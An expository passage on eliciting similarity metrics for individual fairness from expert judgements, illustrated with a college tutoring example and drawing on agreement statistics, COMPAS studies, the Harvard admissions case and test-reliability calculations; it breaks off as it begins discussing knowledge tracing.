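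Ilvento does not assume any particular formula for the distance, but she makes strong assumptions about the judges. Her main results assume that there is one judge or a group who agree on every question, that nobody changes their mind, and that the comparisons and numbers never contradict each other. In a relaxed version, judges may say that two distances are too close to call and may give slightly wrong numbers. The college then needs even fewer numerical answers, but the errors are larger. She also warns that comparing hundreds of students with the same representative could anchor the judges and so bias their answers.

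### The Mahalanobis distance

Other researchers save questions by fixing the form of the distance in advance and using the answers to fill in its weights. Their usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

x and y are two people's lists of features, x − y is the list of differences, and ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. K is a square table of weights. It must be positive semidefinite, which means the quantity under the root is never negative.

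For a college that uses only preparedness and paid work, let a be the difference in score divided by 100 and b the difference in weekly hours divided by 40. The formula becomes

d² = k₁a² + k₂b² + 2k₁₂ab

The weights k₁ and k₂ set how much each feature matters by itself, and k₁₂ applies to the combination. The college's earlier formula only added up the two differences, so it had no weight for the combination.

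Suppose k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.25 and k₁₂ = 0.2. Ben scores 30 points more than Cara and works 20 hours more, so they are 0.46 apart. Eli scores 32 and works 20 hours a week, so Ana scores 30 points more than he does and works 20 hours less. These differences are the same size as those between Ben and Cara, but Ana and Eli are only 0.30 apart. A positive k₁₂ brings students closer together when the one with the lower score also works longer hours, as if the job partly explained the score. Some advisers would want to express this judgement.

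The form also rules out some judgements because it uses only the differences between two people. A gap of 10 points counts the same between scores of 45 and 55, where a student may be about to fail, as between 85 and 95. A college could avoid this by transforming the scores first, but then it has to choose the transformation. Shah points out that the choice of features is part of the standard, since the same table of weights has a different meaning when applied to different features.

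The number of weights grows quickly with the number of features. Two features need three weights, and the 58 features in Yu and colleagues' dropout model would need 1,711. Researchers often reduce this number by assuming that K has low rank, meaning that only a few combinations of features matter. Ilvento suggests this is plausible because nobody can hold a whole college application in mind while reading the next one, so a judge probably compares applicants on a few broad qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

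### Learning from groups and pairs of comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, fit Mahalanobis distances to two kinds of judgement. Both methods start from a fixed way of turning each person into a list of numbers.

FACE starts from groups of people whom experts consider comparable. If the members of a group are alike in the ways that matter, any differences that remain between them must be irrelevant. FACE subtracts each group's average, finds the main directions in which its members still differ, and builds a distance that ignores those directions. Suppose advisers group equally prepared students, and within the group every 10 extra hours of paid work go with a score 5 points lower. FACE would then put Ben, who has 60 points and works 20 hours, at distance zero from a student with 70 points and no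 job.

If people grouped as comparable actually differ in relevant ways, FACE can discard those differences too. Mukherjee and colleagues split the possible error into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part, caused by these mixed groups, that doesn't. If a college chose its groups badly, data on thousands of students would make its estimate of the distance more precise but wouldn't correct the error caused by the groups.

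Their other method, EXPLORE, uses same-or-different verdicts on pairs and allows for inconsistent answers. It assumes that the chance of an expert calling two people comparable is

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d²))

where d is the Mahalanobis distance between them. The chance is 100% when d² is 0, 54% when it is 1 and 9% when it is 3. EXPLORE begins with some table of weights, calculates how probable the experts' actual verdicts would be under it, and adjusts the weights repeatedly to make those verdicts more probable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply clean groups and EXPLORE where there is less consensus.

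They tested both methods on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Embeddings often contain unwanted associations, such as a link between African-American names and unpleasant words. For FACE they used 1,200 popular baby names as one comparable group. For EXPLORE they used 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs that each matched a positive word with a negative one as incomparable. EXPLORE and the best version of FACE each removed five of seven unwanted associations and kept harmless ones, such as the link between flowers and pleasantness. Names suit these methods unusually well because almost everyone agrees that a person's name should not matter. Finding a group of students whom every adviser considers interchangeable would be harder.

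Mukherjee and colleagues also used EXPLORE on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Consistency of the predictions across marital status rose from 0.848 for an ordinary model to 0.966, while balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. They counted two people as comparable if the two were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, and as incomparable if their brackets differed. No expert judged the pairs. The college would be doing the same if it called two students alike because both dropped out, which assumes that the outcome is the right standard of similarity.

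### Triplets from experts who make mistakes

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use triplets alone and expect some of the answers to be wrong. They assume a Mahalanobis distance of low rank, and borrow a standard statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, to describe the mistakes. When an expert has to say whether a is more like b or c, the chance of the answer "b" is

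P("b") = exp(d²(a, c)) / (exp(d²(a, b)) + exp(d²(a, c)))

Suppose the squared distance from a to b is 0.5 and from a to c is 1.5. The expert then names b, the nearer person, with probability e^1.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.5), which is 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. If the difference is 0, the expert is guessing, and if it is 3, the expert names the nearer person 95% of the time.

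The experts' mistakes supply the scale that perfect triplet answers could not. If all the distances grew, experts would make fewer errors, so the error rate shows how large the distances are. On a scale from 0 to 1, as in the tutoring example, two squared distances can't differ by more than 1, so under the model, no expert could be right more than 73% of the time. If the college's advisers were more reliable than that, the fitted distances would go beyond 1. Their size would reflect how consistently the advisers answer, which is an odd basis for a fairness standard, and the college would still have to decide how much difference in treatment each unit of distance should allow.

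The first of the calculation's two stages uses a spectral method to produce a rough estimate. For each person, it uses the triplets about that person to set up a random walk among the others that tends to move towards whoever the experts judged farther away. The share of time the walk spends at each of the others gives an estimate of their squared distance from that person, apart from an unknown constant. Subtracting averages removes the constant, and an eigenvector calculation then finds a table of weights that approximately reproduces the distances.

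The second stage is gradient descent, which improves the estimate in small steps. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that makes the experts' actual answers more probable. From an arbitrary starting point there would be no guarantee of reaching the right weights, which is why the rough estimate is needed. Olson and colleagues prove that, close enough to the true weights, the steps keep getting nearer to them. With n people and T steps, the error in K is at most a constant multiple of

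e^(−T) + 1/n

The first term disappears after a modest number of steps. The second depends on the number of people, n, and halving this term requires doubling n. Since the proof assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, doubling n also multiplies the number of questions by about eight.

Olson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects. In every case they drew the "true" metric at random and simulated the experts' answers from their own model, so the tests show only that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The artificial datasets had 120 people with 20 features each. The researchers included each triplet with probability one half, which gave about 840,000 answers. An adviser who spent ten seconds on each answer would need more than a year of full-time work.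 A table of rank 3 for 20 features has only 57 free weights, so many fewer answers might be enough, but neither the proof nor the tests establish how few.

They then trained models to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them under the true one. For their preferred measure, they took each person, searched for a similar person for whom the model did much worse, and compared the model's errors on the two. Results under the estimated and true metrics differed by less than 1% on every dataset except one on crime in American communities, where the difference was 6.2%.

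The results were less reassuring for the original Lipschitz condition. Olson and colleagues looked for the pair with the largest treatment gap per unit of distance, and the results under the estimated and true metrics differed by 1% to 160%. They attributed this to the instability of a maximum, especially when a tiny distance is in the denominator. That explanation is fair, but the condition must hold for every pair, including the worst-treated one. The 160% error, on the credit card data, was in the safer direction because the estimated metric overstated the model's unfairness. On one artificial dataset, the worst ratio was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one, so a college relying on the estimate would have missed about half of the unfairness.

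Ilvento's main results and the models used by Mukherjee and Olson all assume that a single true metric underlies the answers. They differ in whether a judge may depart from it by mistake, but none of them allows for judges who disagree in principle. Suppose half of a college's advisers believe that w = 0.2 and the other half that w = 1. Asked whether Ana is more like Ben or Cara, the first half always say "Ben" and the second half always say "Cara". A method that treats the split as random error would place Ana equally far from both. That implies w = 0.6, which no adviser believes, and collecting more answers would only make the college more confident in that value.

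Ilvento suggests calculating a separate distance for each judge and, where the disagreements are small, using the smallest distance for each pair. In this example Ana and Ben would be 0.12 apart, and any policy that passed would be acceptable to both groups of judges, but the college would have less freedom to treat students differently. She recommends discussion when the disagreements are strong.

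### Judges who only flag unfair pairs

Some researchers show the judge actual decisions instead of asking about similarity. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state a distance. In each round, a program sets each person's chance of being selected from a new group. The regulator then flags every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two people, and the program adjusts.

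A flag gives much the same information as a triplet. If the regulator objects to Ana's 0.30 and Ben's 0.70, the distance between Ana and Ben must be below 0.40, so w is below 0.76. If he doesn't object, w is at least 0.76. This second inference holds only because Gillen and colleagues assume that he catches every violation. They also assume that the distance is a Mahalanobis distance and that the expected benefit of selecting someone is a weighted sum of the person's features.

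Under these assumptions, the program commits violations larger than a chosen size ε in at most on the order of k²d² log(d/ε) rounds, no matter how many rounds there are. Here k is the number of people in each round and d is the number of features. The program's total benefit falls short of the best fair policy's by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

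A lender that makes decisions every day might find this useful, but a college that offers tutoring once a term would have only about 20 rounds in ten years. With 100 students and 58 features, k²d² is already more than 33 million, so the limit would allow a violation in every round.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, ask much less of the judge, who only has to name one unfair pair per round, if any exists. They drop the Mahalanobis form because they doubt that human judgements follow such a simple formula. They also don't require the triangle inequality, which Ilvento's method needs, so an adviser may find Ana like Ben because their scores match, and Ben like a fourth student because both work long hours, yet see nothing in common between Ana and the fourth student. The judge's idea of distance may also change between rounds.

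In exchange, the fairness guarantee is weaker. The number of rounds with a violation grows roughly with the square root of the total number of rounds, so quadrupling the total roughly doubles the number of unfair rounds. The accuracy lost compared with the best fair policy grows at the same rate. Later work, including *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), offers more efficient algorithms for the same kind of problem.

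When a method learns from a judge's flags, some students receive unfair treatment before the judge objects. The method of Bechavod and colleagues also never calculates a distance, so a college using it would have no metric to publish. Dwork and colleagues had wanted the metric to be public so that people, here students and advisers, could dispute it.

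## Testing whether the experts agree

Kizilcec and Lee think similarity-based fairness is feasible where experts agree on a valid distance. A college can test for agreement by asking several advisers to judge the same pairs of students and comparing their answers. It should do this early, because most methods for turning answers into a distance produce one whether or not the advisers agree.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

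Suppose two advisers each look at the same 100 pairs of students and call every pair "similar" or "not similar".

| | Second adviser: similar | Second adviser: not similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser: similar | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First adviser: not similar | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 pairs, but they would agree on many pairs even if they never opened the records. The first adviser says "similar" 50% of the time and the second 55%. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "similar" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of pairs and both would say "not similar" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%. That makes 50% agreement by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining 50% that the advisers achieve:

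κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 to call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary.

Kappa also depends on which pairs the college picks. Two students drawn at random are usually quite different. Suppose that, out of 100 random pairs, both advisers call 90 "not similar" and 2 "similar", and they disagree about the other 8, with each adviser calling 4 of those "similar". They agree on 92% of pairs, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who rarely say "similar" will agree most of the time by chance. A college should therefore include plenty of close calls and publish the full table next to the kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger panels, using how often two judges picked at random agree about a pair.

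### Why advisers disagree

A kappa of 0.50 could mean that the advisers are careless or that they have different standards. The college can find out which by giving them the same 100 pairs again a few weeks later, in a different order. If each adviser repeats only 75 of their answers, random slips could account for all the disagreement between advisers. If each repeats 95, slips explain little of it, and the advisers probably have different standards.

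Adding advisers helps only when they disagree because of random mistakes. If each adviser had a 70% chance of judging a pair correctly and their mistakes were independent, the majority verdict of 11 advisers would be correct 92% of the time. But a disagreement over how much paid work should count would remain in a panel of any size.

Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and neither kappa nor the repeat test would detect it. If every adviser assumed that students who commute are less committed, the advisers would agree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments when asked again a month later. Agreement is evidence that the judges apply the same standard, but not that the standard is valid. To look for a shared bias, the college would need judges with different backgrounds, including students, or independent evidence about the construct.

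### Three studies of criminal-risk profiles

Three experiments come close to this kind of test, though none concerns students. All three used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica gathered to examine COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. The participants were former jurors, undergraduates, paid annotators and online respondents, and the researchers chose none of them for expertise in criminal justice.

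In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked Americans who had served on a jury to assess the same 200 defendants. Twenty people passed the quality checks. For each defendant, they rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail, and said how confident they were. The table shows the share of defendants jurors granted bail, grouped by each juror's own prediction.

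| Juror's prediction of another crime | Average juror | Strictest juror | Most lenient juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Nearly all the jurors released the defendants they considered safe, but they differed enormously over the ones they considered dangerous. Different forecasts can't fully explain this, since the table compares defendants for whom jurors made the same forecast. Some of the spread may come from how people use a five-point scale, as one juror's "extremely likely" could be another's "likely". The extreme figures may also rest on few defendants. However, jurors gained ten cents whenever their bail decision matched what the defendant went on to do, and lost ten cents when it didn't. A juror who released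 three-quarters of the people he or she expected to reoffend was acting against that incentive, and seems more likely to have done so on principle than by mistake.

Wang and colleagues also fitted distances to the jurors' risk ratings, for instance by treating defendants with equal ratings as similar. They used ratings because institutions often have records of past judgements but would have to collect triplets from scratch. A college could try the same with old tutoring decisions, which would save advisers time. But if the advisers' cut-offs had varied as much as the jurors' did for bail, two equally prepared students could look dissimilar only because different advisers had handled their cases.

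*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* reports a study of 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 randomly chosen pairs of defendants and said which pairs a prediction model should treat equally. The researchers did not report how often students agreed about a pair. They trained a separate model to satisfy each student's demands and measured how much accuracy it lost. With no demands, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Under the demands that reduced accuracy most, it did no better than chance and was wrong 50% of the time.

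The model generally lost more accuracy when students made more demands, with a correlation of about 0.69. But even among students who made about 16 demands each, the error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the nature of the demands matters as well as their number. Some of the variation could be luck, because a student might draw pairs that are harder to reconcile with accurate prediction. Giving every student the same 50 pairs would have ruled this out and allowed the researchers to measure agreement between students with kappa.

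Shah does report Fleiss' kappa for ten annotators, which was 0.549 on 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 0.512 on 500 pairs of white defendants. If about half of the answers were "similar", two annotators picked at random would have agreed on roughly three pairs in four. The annotators all saw the same few facts, such as age, charge and criminal history, so differences in what they knew about a defendant can't explain their disagreement. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they described two defendants as similarly situated if giving them significantly different risk scores would be unfair, which leaves each annotator to decide what makes a difference unfair.

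A college also has to choose a tolerance, the largest gap in risk scores it will accept between similar individuals. Shah showed 30 Black and 30 white respondents the risk scores for 200 pairs each and asked whether each gap was acceptable. All the pairs were similar according to a distance fitted to the annotators' answers. The estimated chance of accepting a gap fell to 50% at a gap of 0.039 for the median Black respondent and 0.063 for the median white respondent.

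Those medians do not establish that the two panels have different standards. A stricter summary takes the largest gap up to which a respondent accepted at least 90% of cases. Its medians were 0.035 and 0.060, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.075. Respondents within each panel differed far more than the panels did. On this summary, the middle half of the Black respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100 and the middle half of the white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. Kappa was 0.40 and 0.43, lower than for similarity.

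Shah told these respondents that each pair had already been confirmed as similar. A respondent who thought two defendants were quite different could show this only by accepting a large gap. A college that runs the two stages separately would have the same problem unless it let advisers reject a pair as dissimilar in the second stage.

### Teachers judging students and their work

Schools have long used a related task called comparative judgement, in which teachers look at two pieces of student work at a time and say which is better. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns thousands of these verdicts into a score for each piece. Two pieces are close in quality if the teachers split evenly between them, and further apart the more the teachers agree on which is better. This gives a distance between pieces of work, but only for the one quality the teachers judged.

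Supporters of the method point to its high reliability. Alastair Pollitt, who developed an adaptive version in which a computer uses earlier verdicts to choose each new pair, reported figures above 0.9. Tom Bramley of the exam board Cambridge Assessment challenged such figures in 2015. The adaptive version tends to pair work that appears equal in quality, so early mistakes get fewer chances of correction and the scores spread out more than they should. In Bramley's simulations, the usual reliability statistic could look respectable even when the judges answered at random. A school can avoid the problem by choosing pairs without looking at earlier verdicts. It can also split the judges into two groups, calculate scores separately for each and check whether they match.

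Bramley objects more to the statistic than to the teachers, who may well agree about the quality of an essay. But even a sound reliability figure would not show that the scores are valid, because two groups of teachers who both reward neat handwriting would produce matching scores.

Teachers' judgements of students, rather than of single pieces of work, match test results only moderately. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) pooled 75 studies and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements of achievement and standardised test results, which means the two share about 40% of their variation (0.63 squared). The correlation was higher when teachers knew what their judgements would be compared with, which is some reason to tell advisers exactly which construct they are judging.

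A correlation of 0.63 doesn't show which measure is better. A teacher may know that a student was ill on the day of the test, or may underrate a quiet student. If the college built one distance from test scores and another from teachers' judgements, the two would often differ on which students are similar.

### Two economists and Harvard's applicants

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, two economists had the same detailed records but disagreed about which applicants to compare. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University was the expert for Students for Fair Admissions, a campaign group that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. David Card of Berkeley was Harvard's expert. Both used regression to estimate whether applicants of different races had different chances of admission after controlling for other features. Controlling for a feature means treating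 it as a difference that may count. A college makes the same decision when it includes a feature in a distance.

Their best-known dispute was over the "personal rating", a score that admissions staff gave for qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. Arcidiacono left the rating out, arguing that race had influenced it and that controlling for it would therefore hide part of the discrimination. Card included it, arguing that it carried information about applicants that grades and test scores miss. They also disagreed about parents' occupations, and about whether to include recruited athletes and the children of alumni. Asian American applicants had a lower chance of admission than comparable white applicants under Arcidiacono's choices, but the difference was not statistically significant under Card's.

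The two economists disagreed about whether the personal rating measured character or bias, and more records would not have settled that. Their disagreement is the dispute between Friedler and colleagues' two worldviews, applied to a single variable. The trial judge sided with Harvard in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled against the university in 2023 because its admissions process took race into account, and did not decide which economist had chosen the right controls.

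The case is extreme, since each side hired its own expert and much depended on the result. Still, it counts against the hope that expertise and plentiful data will lead to an agreed metric.

### A regulator chooses the variables

Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose a metric. The US government has since tried something similar for admissions, though it chose only the variables, not a distance. The Department of Education's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request; Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS)* (2025), published in August, proposed requiring selective four-year colleges to report how many people applied, were admitted and enrolled, for each combination of race and sex. Colleges would break these numbers down by fifths of test scores and of school grades, and by family income, parents' education and eligibility for Pell Grants,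 which are federal aid for students from poorer families. The Association for Institutional Research, a professional body for people who compile college data, lists the same breakdowns for the survey, known as ACTS, which opened on 18 December 2025.

These breakdowns imply a rough view of which applicants are comparable. They leave out essays, recommendations and any equivalent of Harvard's personal rating, so a comparison limited to them would follow Arcidiacono on that point, intentionally or not. The Department of Education acknowledged that the data alone cannot determine whether a college is discriminating, but said it might use them to decide where to focus enforcement. The Institute for Higher Education Policy argues in *All the ways ED's latest admissions data collection went wrong* (2026) that the data cannot prove whether race was a determining factor in an admissions decision.

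Choosing the variables also left many definitions open. IHEP's *Three Major Concerns About ED's New Admissions Data Collection* raises the questions of which test scores a college should report for someone who submitted several, and how to convert a school grade average that gives extra weight to advanced courses if the transcript shows no other. If an applicant scored 1250 in spring and 1340 in autumn, one college might report the better score and another the average, which would place the same applicant in different fifths.

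The government normally brings in a panel of experts to settle such questions before it changes this kind of survey. This time it had a presidential deadline of 120 days and skipped the panel. It received more than 3,400 comments on the plan, many of them about unclear definitions and poor data, and it changed the reporting templates twice after the survey had opened. Judge Saylor (2026) recounts this history in *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* and calls the process "rushed and chaotic". He had blocked the survey on 3 April 2026 for the 17 states that sued, and on 24 April he extended the block to about 178 other institutions, including Harvard. The survey still applied to everyone else. He thought the government probably had the authority to collect the data, but he objected to how it had done so.

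Saylor also pointed out that the statistics agency running the survey was due to close. The states said its staff had fallen from about 100 to 3, but the government said 13 remained. If colleges rely on an outside body for a metric, that body needs staff to answer questions about it and revise it.

*Institutions Outline Challenges Collecting ACTS Data* (Alonso, 2026) reported in September on a survey of 596 institutions. Only 17% had all seven years of the undergraduate data the government wanted, and 87% said ambiguous definitions had made the work harder. Some had not kept records of applicants who never enrolled. The government has also sought individual applicants' records, which would allow much finer comparisons than the totals that institutions report. On 2 November, a different judge dismissed its lawsuit for Harvard's admissions records because it had not taken the required steps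 before suing, according to *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle* (Rahman, 2026). The government may file the case again.

### When agreement is likely

Experts are probably most likely to agree when a college's question resembles comparative judgement, in which teachers comparing two essays have the same evidence and judge a single quality. They are probably least likely to agree when it resembles the Harvard case, in which the economists disagreed about what an important piece of evidence meant, in a dispute over places at one of the country's most selective universities.

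Visible evidence and a narrow question do not ensure that experts agree. Shah's annotators had both, but their kappa was only about 0.5. They lacked a shared construct, because nobody had told them what similarity should depend on. A college could give its advisers one by asking, for instance, "Are these two students equally ready for the second algebra course?" The advisers could then all look at the students' answers to the same placement test. I expect a much higher kappa for that question than for "Do these two students deserve the same chance of admission?", but a college should measure it.

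Stakes probably matter too. An adviser who loses an argument about an hour of tutoring can let it go, but rejected applicants and their lawyers have strong reason to contest each weight. Narrowing the question, however, leaves part of the decision unresolved. Even if advisers agree about readiness for algebra, the college still has to decide whether Ben's 20 hours of paid work should count towards getting a tutor.

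### Combining judges who disagree

Suppose six of ten advisers set w, the weight for paid work, at 0.2 and the other four set it at 1. The first group puts Ana and Ben 0.12 apart, and the second puts them 0.52 apart. Ana and Ben's chances of getting a tutor are still 0.30 and 0.70, a gap of 0.40. Whether that gap is fair depends on how the college combines the advisers' views.

| Rule | Largest gap allowed | Gap of 0.40 |
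|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 0.12 | unfair |
| A majority must object | 0.12 | unfair |
| Use the average w, 0.52 | 0.28 | unfair |
| Everyone must object | 0.52 | allowed |

Majority vote is simple, but its result can change abruptly. If two of the six advisers switched to w = 1, the largest gap allowed would jump from 0.12 to 0.52. Majority vote also hides how divided the panel was. Shah fitted the distance to majority verdicts, so a pair that annotators called similar by ten votes to none got the same label as a pair they called similar by six to four. Shah counted ties as "not similar", which leaves the two people in a tied pair without protection. A college could reasonably count ties as "similar" instead, and should announce its choice in advance.

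Weighting keeps more of the information. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, the penalty for treating two people differently is

penalty = share of judges who object × (gap − allowed gap)

and it is zero if the gap is within the allowance. If six advisers in ten want Ana and Ben treated alike and the college allows a gap of 0.10, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. If only one adviser wants this, it is 0.03. The model may break some demands as long as the average penalty stays within a budget. Judges can also demand that one person do at least as well as another, so advisers could say that Ben's chance must not be lower than Ana's, which a distance cannot express.

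A model that is allowed to violate some fairness demands may violate the ones that would reduce its accuracy most. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 demands from their 43 students, they found that a model could violate roughly a quarter of them and be as accurate as one with no fairness demands. The violated demands were the ones that would have changed the predictions, so a college that allowed that many violations would get the same predictions as if it had never consulted its advisers.

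The decisions of former jurors in the study by Wang and colleagues offer little support for giving more weight to confident judges. One juror's bail decisions matched the outcome 82.8% of the time when the juror felt confident and 59.4% of the time otherwise. For another, the figures were 58.0% and 62.1%, so that juror's confidence was not a sign of greater accuracy.

The college could instead enforce only the limits that everyone accepts. All ten advisers put Ana and Cara 0.32 apart, because neither has a job, so the college can hold its schedule to that limit without overruling anybody. For Ana and Ben, it would step in only if the gap in their treatment exceeded 0.52, when all ten advisers would object. Under this "everyone must object" rule, a single permissive adviser can remove protection from a pair. If one objection were enough, a single strict adviser could force the college to treat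 nearly everyone alike.

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, estimate a separate standard for each person before combining any. They first ask the person which features can never justify unequal outcomes, then use comparisons between two defendants to estimate how much the person thinks the other features should matter. A college that did this could see whether its advisers disagree about counting paid work at all or only about its weight. Yaghini and colleagues tested their method on paid online workers, and warn against settling moral dilemmas by the average opinion of ordinary people.

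Ilvento advised having the judges talk when they strongly disagree. Discussion should work best where advisers have different information. One may have assumed that Ben works for spending money, while another knows that he pays his family's rent. But discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to the most senior person. The college can guard against this by collecting private answers before and after the discussion, along with written reasons for any change. If the advisers still disagree about paid work once they know the same facts, someone with the authority to set college policy has to choose w and defend the choice to students.

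## Measuring similarity from student records and frequent assessment

Even if the college's advisers agree on a distance that depends only on preparedness, the college still has to find out how prepared each student is. Kizilcec and Lee expect plentiful data and frequent assessment to help with this. They are right about random errors in test scores, and a short calculation shows how large the benefit is.

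### What averaging quizzes does

A quiz score depends partly on luck. Ana may have slept badly, or the questions may have covered the one topic she revised. If she could take endless comparable quizzes, her average would be her true score. Measurement error is the gap between that true score and her score on a particular quiz. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students and not this error:

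reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average.

Suppose true preparedness has a standard deviation of 15 points and one quiz has a reliability of 0.5. Half of the variance in scores is error, so the error also has a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two students' scores includes both students' errors, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²) = 21.2 points. If Ana's true score is 62 and Cara's is 30, the 32 points between them are 1.5 times this standard deviation. Cara would outscore Ana on about one quiz in fifteen, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

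When the college averages k quizzes, the students' true scores stay the same but their errors partly cancel out, which divides the error variance by k. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average from the reliability r of one quiz:

reliability of k quizzes = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For eight quizzes with r = 0.5, this is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89.

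| Quizzes averaged | Reliability | Error in one student's score | Error in the difference between two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

After eight quizzes, the 32-point difference between Ana and Cara is 4.3 times the error, and Cara has almost no chance of scoring higher than Ana. The 2-point difference between Ana and Ben is still well within the error. The college would need about 113 quizzes to bring the error down to 2 points, and even then it could not be confident which of the two was better prepared. For a fairness check, it only needs to know that they are close.

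Random error especially harms students who are truly close. A distance can't be negative, so errors in either direction tend to push these students apart. On a single quiz, Ana and Ben would score 17 points apart on average, and the Lipschitz condition would allow a gap of 0.17 in their chances of getting a tutor instead of 0.02. With eight quizzes, the average distance falls to about 6 points. Ana and Cara would score about 33 points apart even on one quiz, close to the true 32. A noisy score therefore weakens the rule mainly for similar students, whom it is meant to protect, which is a good reason to assess students more than once.

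The college can estimate the reliability of its own quizzes by averaging each student's scores on the four odd-numbered quizzes and on the four even-numbered ones, then correlating the two averages across students. If the correlation is 0.80, that is the reliability of four quizzes, and the formula with k = 2 gives 0.89 for all eight. Large standardised tests commonly reach about 0.9 in a single sitting because they contain many questions that the publisher has already tried out. A five-minute quiz by one lecturer will usually be much less reliable, so a college with frequent quizzes may know no more about its students than a college with one good test.

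### When students learn between quizzes

The formula assumes that the quizzes are comparable, that their errors are independent and that each student's preparedness stays the same. Adding badly written quizzes helps less than the formula predicts. Giving all eight quizzes in the week when Ana has flu also helps less, because the flu affects all her scores. Spreading the quizzes over the term avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove errors that persist all term, such as those caused by questions that disadvantage one group.

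Spreading the quizzes out also gives students time to learn. Suppose Ben scored 46 on the first quiz and gained 4 points on each one after that, reaching 74 on the eighth. His average is 60. Ana scored 62 on every quiz. Their averages differ by 2 points, but Ben is now 12 points ahead.

The college could use only the last two quizzes. Ben's true average over those is 72, close to his current level, but the error in one student's score doubles from 5.3 points to 10.6. Fitting a straight line through all eight scores and taking its value at the last quiz is slightly better, with an error of 9.7 points if students improve steadily. When students learn at different and unknown rates, eight quizzes estimate a student's current level only about as precisely as two and a half quizzes would if that level were constant. Frequent assessment therefore measures a student's average level over the term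 much more precisely than the current level, and the current level is presumably what the college wants for a tutoring offer.

### Students who answer different questions

Averages also mislead when students face questions of different difficulty. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach to modern test scoring, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student on one scale. A common version, the two-parameter model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

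P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a student one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. A scoring program estimates θ as the value that makes the student's actual answers most probable. The college can then compare Ana and Ben even if Ana took a hard quiz and Ben took an easy one.

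The model also gives an uncertainty for each student. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a question exactly at Ana's level contributes 0.25, so sixteen of them add up to 4 and the standard error is 0.5. If one unit on the scale corresponds to 15 points of preparedness, this standard error is 7.5 points, the same as from averaging four of the quizzes above. A question three units too easy for her contributes only 0.045, so she would have to answer about 89 of them to reach the same precision. Adaptive tests therefore choose each new question to be close in difficulty to the current estimate of the student's ability.

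Choosing questions well can therefore matter more for a metric than asking many of them. A college could hold thousands of Ana's answers to easy exercises and still know little about how much harder a problem she could solve.

### Estimating knowledge from practice

Item response theory usually treats ability as fixed during a test. Knowledge tracing updates its estimate of a student's knowledge after each answer, and many tutoring programs use it to decide when a student may move on to the next skill. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares the older Bayesian version with newer ones that use neural networks.

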